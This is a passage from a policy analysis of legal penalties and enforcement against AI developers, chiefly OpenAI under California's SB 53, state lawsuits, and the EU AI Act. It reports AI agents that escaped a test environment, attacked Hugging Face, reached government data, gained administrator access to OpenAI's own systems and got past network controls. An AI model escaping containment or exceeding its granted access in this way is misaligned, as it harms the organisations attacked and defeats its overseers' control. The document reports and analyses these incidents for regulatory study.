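The second accusation concerns OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company published the framework in May to meet the law's requirements. In it, OpenAI committed to assess each new model for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign a risk tier from one to three for each danger. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in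 September without assigning any tiers.

OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the basis of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted particular legal requirements. OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project objects that that framework has no category for loss of control.

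The maximum fine would be $3 million if a court counted each release as one violation, $12 million if it counted each missing tier, and $1 million if it saw a single continuing omission. Even if the Midas Project is right, this would be a lapse or a misreading of the company's own promise rather than evasion or defiance. OpenAI published its assessments, so anyone could see what they lacked, and it did not refuse to obey the law.

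The Midas Project needed only public documents to find these alleged breaches, but as a private group it cannot take the case to court. The attorney general sued OpenAI in November over other conduct, and by then neither accusation had led to a reported fine.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) escaped from an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents allegedly took part over two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

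SB 53 did not cover the hack (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, described earlier, helps explain why. The best-known failure of control during AI testing therefore happened while an announced penalty was in force but largely did not apply.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the end of the month. He said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) that developers had a "moral and legal responsibility" to prevent cyberattacks during testing as well as after release.

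### What California is suing over

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, but not SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is the state's public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

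Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models under strict control. He also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' systems. The lawsuit covers more than Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK, the state says that OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June. OpenAI also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

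One allegation in the complaint resembles an SB 53 violation. Bonta claims that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and under SB 53 a large developer that departs from its published safety framework can be fined up to $1 million. The state could also rely on SB 53 indirectly, because a plaintiff can use a breach of another statute to prove an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But IBTimes UK reports that the state is seeking a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so it appears that California is not invoking the penalty it announced for AI developers.

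The older law may be the greater risk for OpenAI. If the two named defendants each paid $2,500 for 80 incidents, they would owe only $400,000. But a court could instead count each misleading statement, or each person it reached, as a violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. At $1,250 per violation, that implies more than 240,000 violations. The penalties were imposed under the Unfair Competition Law and a related law on false advertising. A developer that assumed misconduct in California could cost it at most $1 million per violation would have overlooked this risk.

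The state also wants a judge to order safer testing and OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Taking those profits would directly address the gain from a violation, which SB 53's fine does not. But the profits may be hard to calculate, because OpenAI was testing models rather than selling them when the agents escaped.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's lawsuit against the company "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions.

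Reuters reports that OpenAI and other AI firms have disclosed a series of breakouts by agents, often weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. But similar problems at other firms would not excuse OpenAI if it made false statements about its own testing. *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the attorney general said in September that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic. It would be easier to show that OpenAI was treated unequally if another company had caused comparable damage and made comparable promises but faced no action.

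The parties also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated. Bonta alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The company denies stonewalling and says it briefed his office several times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Hiding incidents that it had to report to the investigators would be evasion, and openly refusing to hand over documents after losing in court would be defiance. Arguing about how much a subpoena covers is an ordinary legal dispute. No court has yet decided which of these describes OpenAI's conduct.

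The lawsuit is some evidence that California is willing to act against a company it depends on. In 2026 the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital for the industry, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. This helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, so developers might have expected the state to back down. But filing a case is much easier than winning an order that slows a company's work, and the state could still settle.

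Even without a penalty, the case could reveal what OpenAI knew before the attack. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor whom Myrow interviewed, pointed to discovery, when each side has to give the other relevant evidence. A settlement could keep much of that information private, though.

### Florida's attempt to stop new models

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over alleged harm to ChatGPT users. On 28 September he asked the court to bar the company, while the case continues, from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

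The request has no compute threshold, so it would apply equally to a small experimental model and a leading one. It also does not enforce any penalty Florida had announced in advance for unsafe training. Uthmeier relies on general consumer protection, negligence and public nuisance laws, which give a developer little warning that a court might halt its research.

Much of Uthmeier's argument uses OpenAI's own warnings. Altman had told the United Nations Security Council that the company should not train models without an extremely strong case that humans could control them. Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, had warned of "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. Uthmeier said the company was asking the government to "tie them to the mast", and that he was obliging. Using such statements in court could persuade executives to act on them, but it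 could also lead executives to discuss risks less openly, which would deprive regulators of useful evidence.

OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and wanted rules for the whole industry. It had earlier tried to move the lawsuit to federal court, but a federal judge returned it to Florida's courts. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* points out that the injunction provision Uthmeier cites applies "throughout the state", so an order might not reach work elsewhere, including at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. The judge had not yet ruled on the request when FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* covered it in late September.

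Other officials have taken milder steps. Fifteen states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Myrow adds that the states told OpenAI to keep its records, and that the Federal Trade Commission had opened an industry-wide investigation that could take years.

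### Signing and refusing in Europe

In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers had to take a position on the code before any fine was possible. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

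Refusing to sign is lawful, but Meta still has to meet the Act's duties and demonstrate compliance in another way. The Commission encouraged developers to sign by saying it would focus on whether signatories followed the code, while companies that did not sign might receive more requests for information. Developers may have signed to make supervision more predictable, to please European customers, or because the code asked for little they were not already doing. Their signatures commit them to certain practices but do not show how well they carry out those practices.

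In September 2026, the month after its power to impose fines took effect, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies. A request creates a duty to answer accurately, without accusing the company of anything. The Commission can enforce this duty fairly easily because it can fine a company for a misleading answer without first proving that a model is dangerous. Writing to so many companies also makes it harder for any of them to complain of being singled out. But the Commission must then check more than 30 sets of answers, and a developer with a weak answer may hope to be checked late.

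### Leaving, withholding and going to court

Developers have been quicker to threaten to leave a jurisdiction than to actually leave. In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said the company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. The Act applies to models on the European market wherever the developer is based, so OpenAI would have had to give up its European customers to avoid it.

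A developer can withhold one product from a market, which costs less than leaving the market entirely. In 2024, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the EU because of the region's unpredictable regulation. Its main concern was data protection law rather than a penalty for unsafe training. A developer can comply with a rule by keeping a product out of the EU, but European users then lose the product, and the training run may go ahead unchanged.

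Developers have also withheld access without any announced penalty. The White House had no specific authority to block a release, but it asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but would have risked worse relations with the government. Such informal pressure can be quick, but other developers cannot use it to predict what the government will object to next.

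The clearest lawful challenges come from xAI, which has sued over a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data (Goodwin, 2026) and over Colorado's AI Act. Neither case challenges SB 53 or a compute threshold, but the Colorado case shows what a lawsuit can achieve. xAI filed that complaint on 9 April 2026 (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*). On 27 April a judge barred Colorado from enforcing alleged violations until the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction (Faegre Drinker, 2026). By June the state also had a new law with a substantially lighter burden.

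After 18 days of litigation, xAI obtained a delay in enforcement. Concealment could not have delayed enforcement as safely. A company that expects such delays will give a penalty less weight from the day the legislature announces it. A court hold can last longer than a training run, so even a law that courts eventually uphold may deter nothing in the meantime. The remedy is faster court review rather than punishing companies for suing, since some rules turn out to be unlawful.

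### Lobbying against the rules, and for them

OpenAI's position on state regulation has changed, although accounts differ on how much. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law the company had opposed. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* is more cautious. In a letter to California's governor in August 2025, OpenAI warned about the cost of fragmented regulation and asked him to align state rules with federal and international ones, but did not name SB 53.

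The campaign around the bill was harsher than that letter. In October 2025, Nathan Calvin of Encode, a policy group with three full-time employees, accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine SB 53 while legislators were debating it, as Fortune (2025) reports. OpenAI had sent him a subpoena in its court battle with Elon Musk, which he said the company had used as a pretext to target its critics. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said he had received one too. OpenAI replied that it wanted to know who was funding groups that had taken Musk's side. Subpoenas are lawful, but the cost of answering one could discourage small organisations from looking for violations. Such organisations have done some of that work in these disputes, and California has no inspectors to do it.

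On 22 August 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. According to Diario TI, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get around other organisations' security, and to protect their systems throughout development. This would extend the law to the stage when the July attack happened.

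The proposal might reflect a real change of mind after a frightening incident. It would also make rivals pay for precautions that OpenAI was already taking, and it might lead legislators to adopt the company's version of a reform that was likely anyway. OpenAI could have all three motives, but whether the new duty would come with a larger fine matters more for deterrence, because $1 million would hardly affect a company that loses control of hundreds of agents.

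Other parts of the industry have fought the rules through elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced in 2025 that it would oppose the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. This is lawful, but it may weaken deterrence, since legislators elsewhere could conclude that they will lose their seats if they propose a heavy penalty.

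### Why the pauses are weak evidence

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in less than three months, which is the strongest apparent evidence of restraint. On 18 August it reported that it had strengthened containment, expanded monitoring and slowed some training while it assessed its safeguards. On 25 September it announced that all training of its most capable models remained paused, along with all testing and use of those models with tools. Anthropic also paused some of its work in 2026.

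OpenAI's first slowdown and its September pause were both responses to specific technical problems. The slowdown came a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and the pause came after an agent reached a public chatbot through a gap in the training environment's network controls. The slowdown could be mistaken for an effect of the AI Act because OpenAI reported it 16 days after the Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August.

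Even without the threat of fines, a company would have had good reasons to stop. California alleges that OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator-level access. Agents with that access could damage the company's research or leak its models. Business customers are also unlikely to trust a developer that cannot contain its own experiments.

Political pressure was also growing. State attorneys general were investigating, and a researcher had publicly resigned from Anthropic, accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. Forlini notes that Altman was calling for federal regulation and for help in negotiating an international slowdown. A pause made that appeal more credible. It also gave OpenAI an answer to Florida's request for an injunction, but that request came three days after the announcement, so it cannot have caused the pause.

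The size of the fines helps indicate which explanations are plausible. In the earlier example of a stop order, a two-week halt cost up to $134 million. Avoiding California's $1 million fine would not justify that expense, even if detection were certain. Avoiding a fine of 3 percent of turnover under the AI Act might, since the expected penalty in the earlier illustrative case was $180 million. The AI Act's fines could therefore have been one consideration, but nothing OpenAI said publicly about its pauses suggests that they were.

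The pauses are equally weak evidence that penalties do not work. Executives may have worried about lawsuits or new legislation without saying so. OpenAI might also have fixed its test environment before July if the fines had been larger.

### What a causal study would need

To separate these explanations, a researcher would first need to know what developers planned for each large training run: the intended start date and size, the scheduled safety steps, any later changes, and who decided on them and why. If a company cancels a run because its lawyers warned of a fine, there is no public record of it. Internal messages could reveal such a decision, and discovery in California's lawsuit might uncover some of them at one company.

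The study would also need a measure of violations that does not depend on what companies choose to disclose. Otherwise, if a new penalty led companies to report more violations or hide more of them, the change could be mistaken for a change in how many occurred. Audits of randomly chosen runs, with the same checks before and after a penalty took effect, would avoid this problem. Interviews could establish what managers believed about the size of the fine and the chance of paying it.

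The hardest part of measuring how developers have responded to the penalties is finding a comparison group. SB 53's fines apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so a researcher could compare companies just above and below that threshold, but hardly any companies near it train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. A researcher could also compare states, since penalties start later in New York and Illinois than in California, but the same developers operate in all three and are unlikely to train models differently for each.

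With so few developers, even a perfect experiment would provide weak evidence. Suppose a regulator randomly chose three of six developers to face a higher fine, and those three then had the fewest violations. There are 20 ways to choose three developers from six, so this result would occur by chance one time in 20 even if the fine had no effect.

Comparing different duties within the same company would be more practical. Only some duties carry a fine, and others will become finable on a known date, such as the audits that Illinois will require from 2028. If a developer improved on the finable duties while its other safety practices stayed the same, general public pressure would be a less likely explanation. The company might have moved staff from those other practices to the finable duties, so a researcher would have to measure both.
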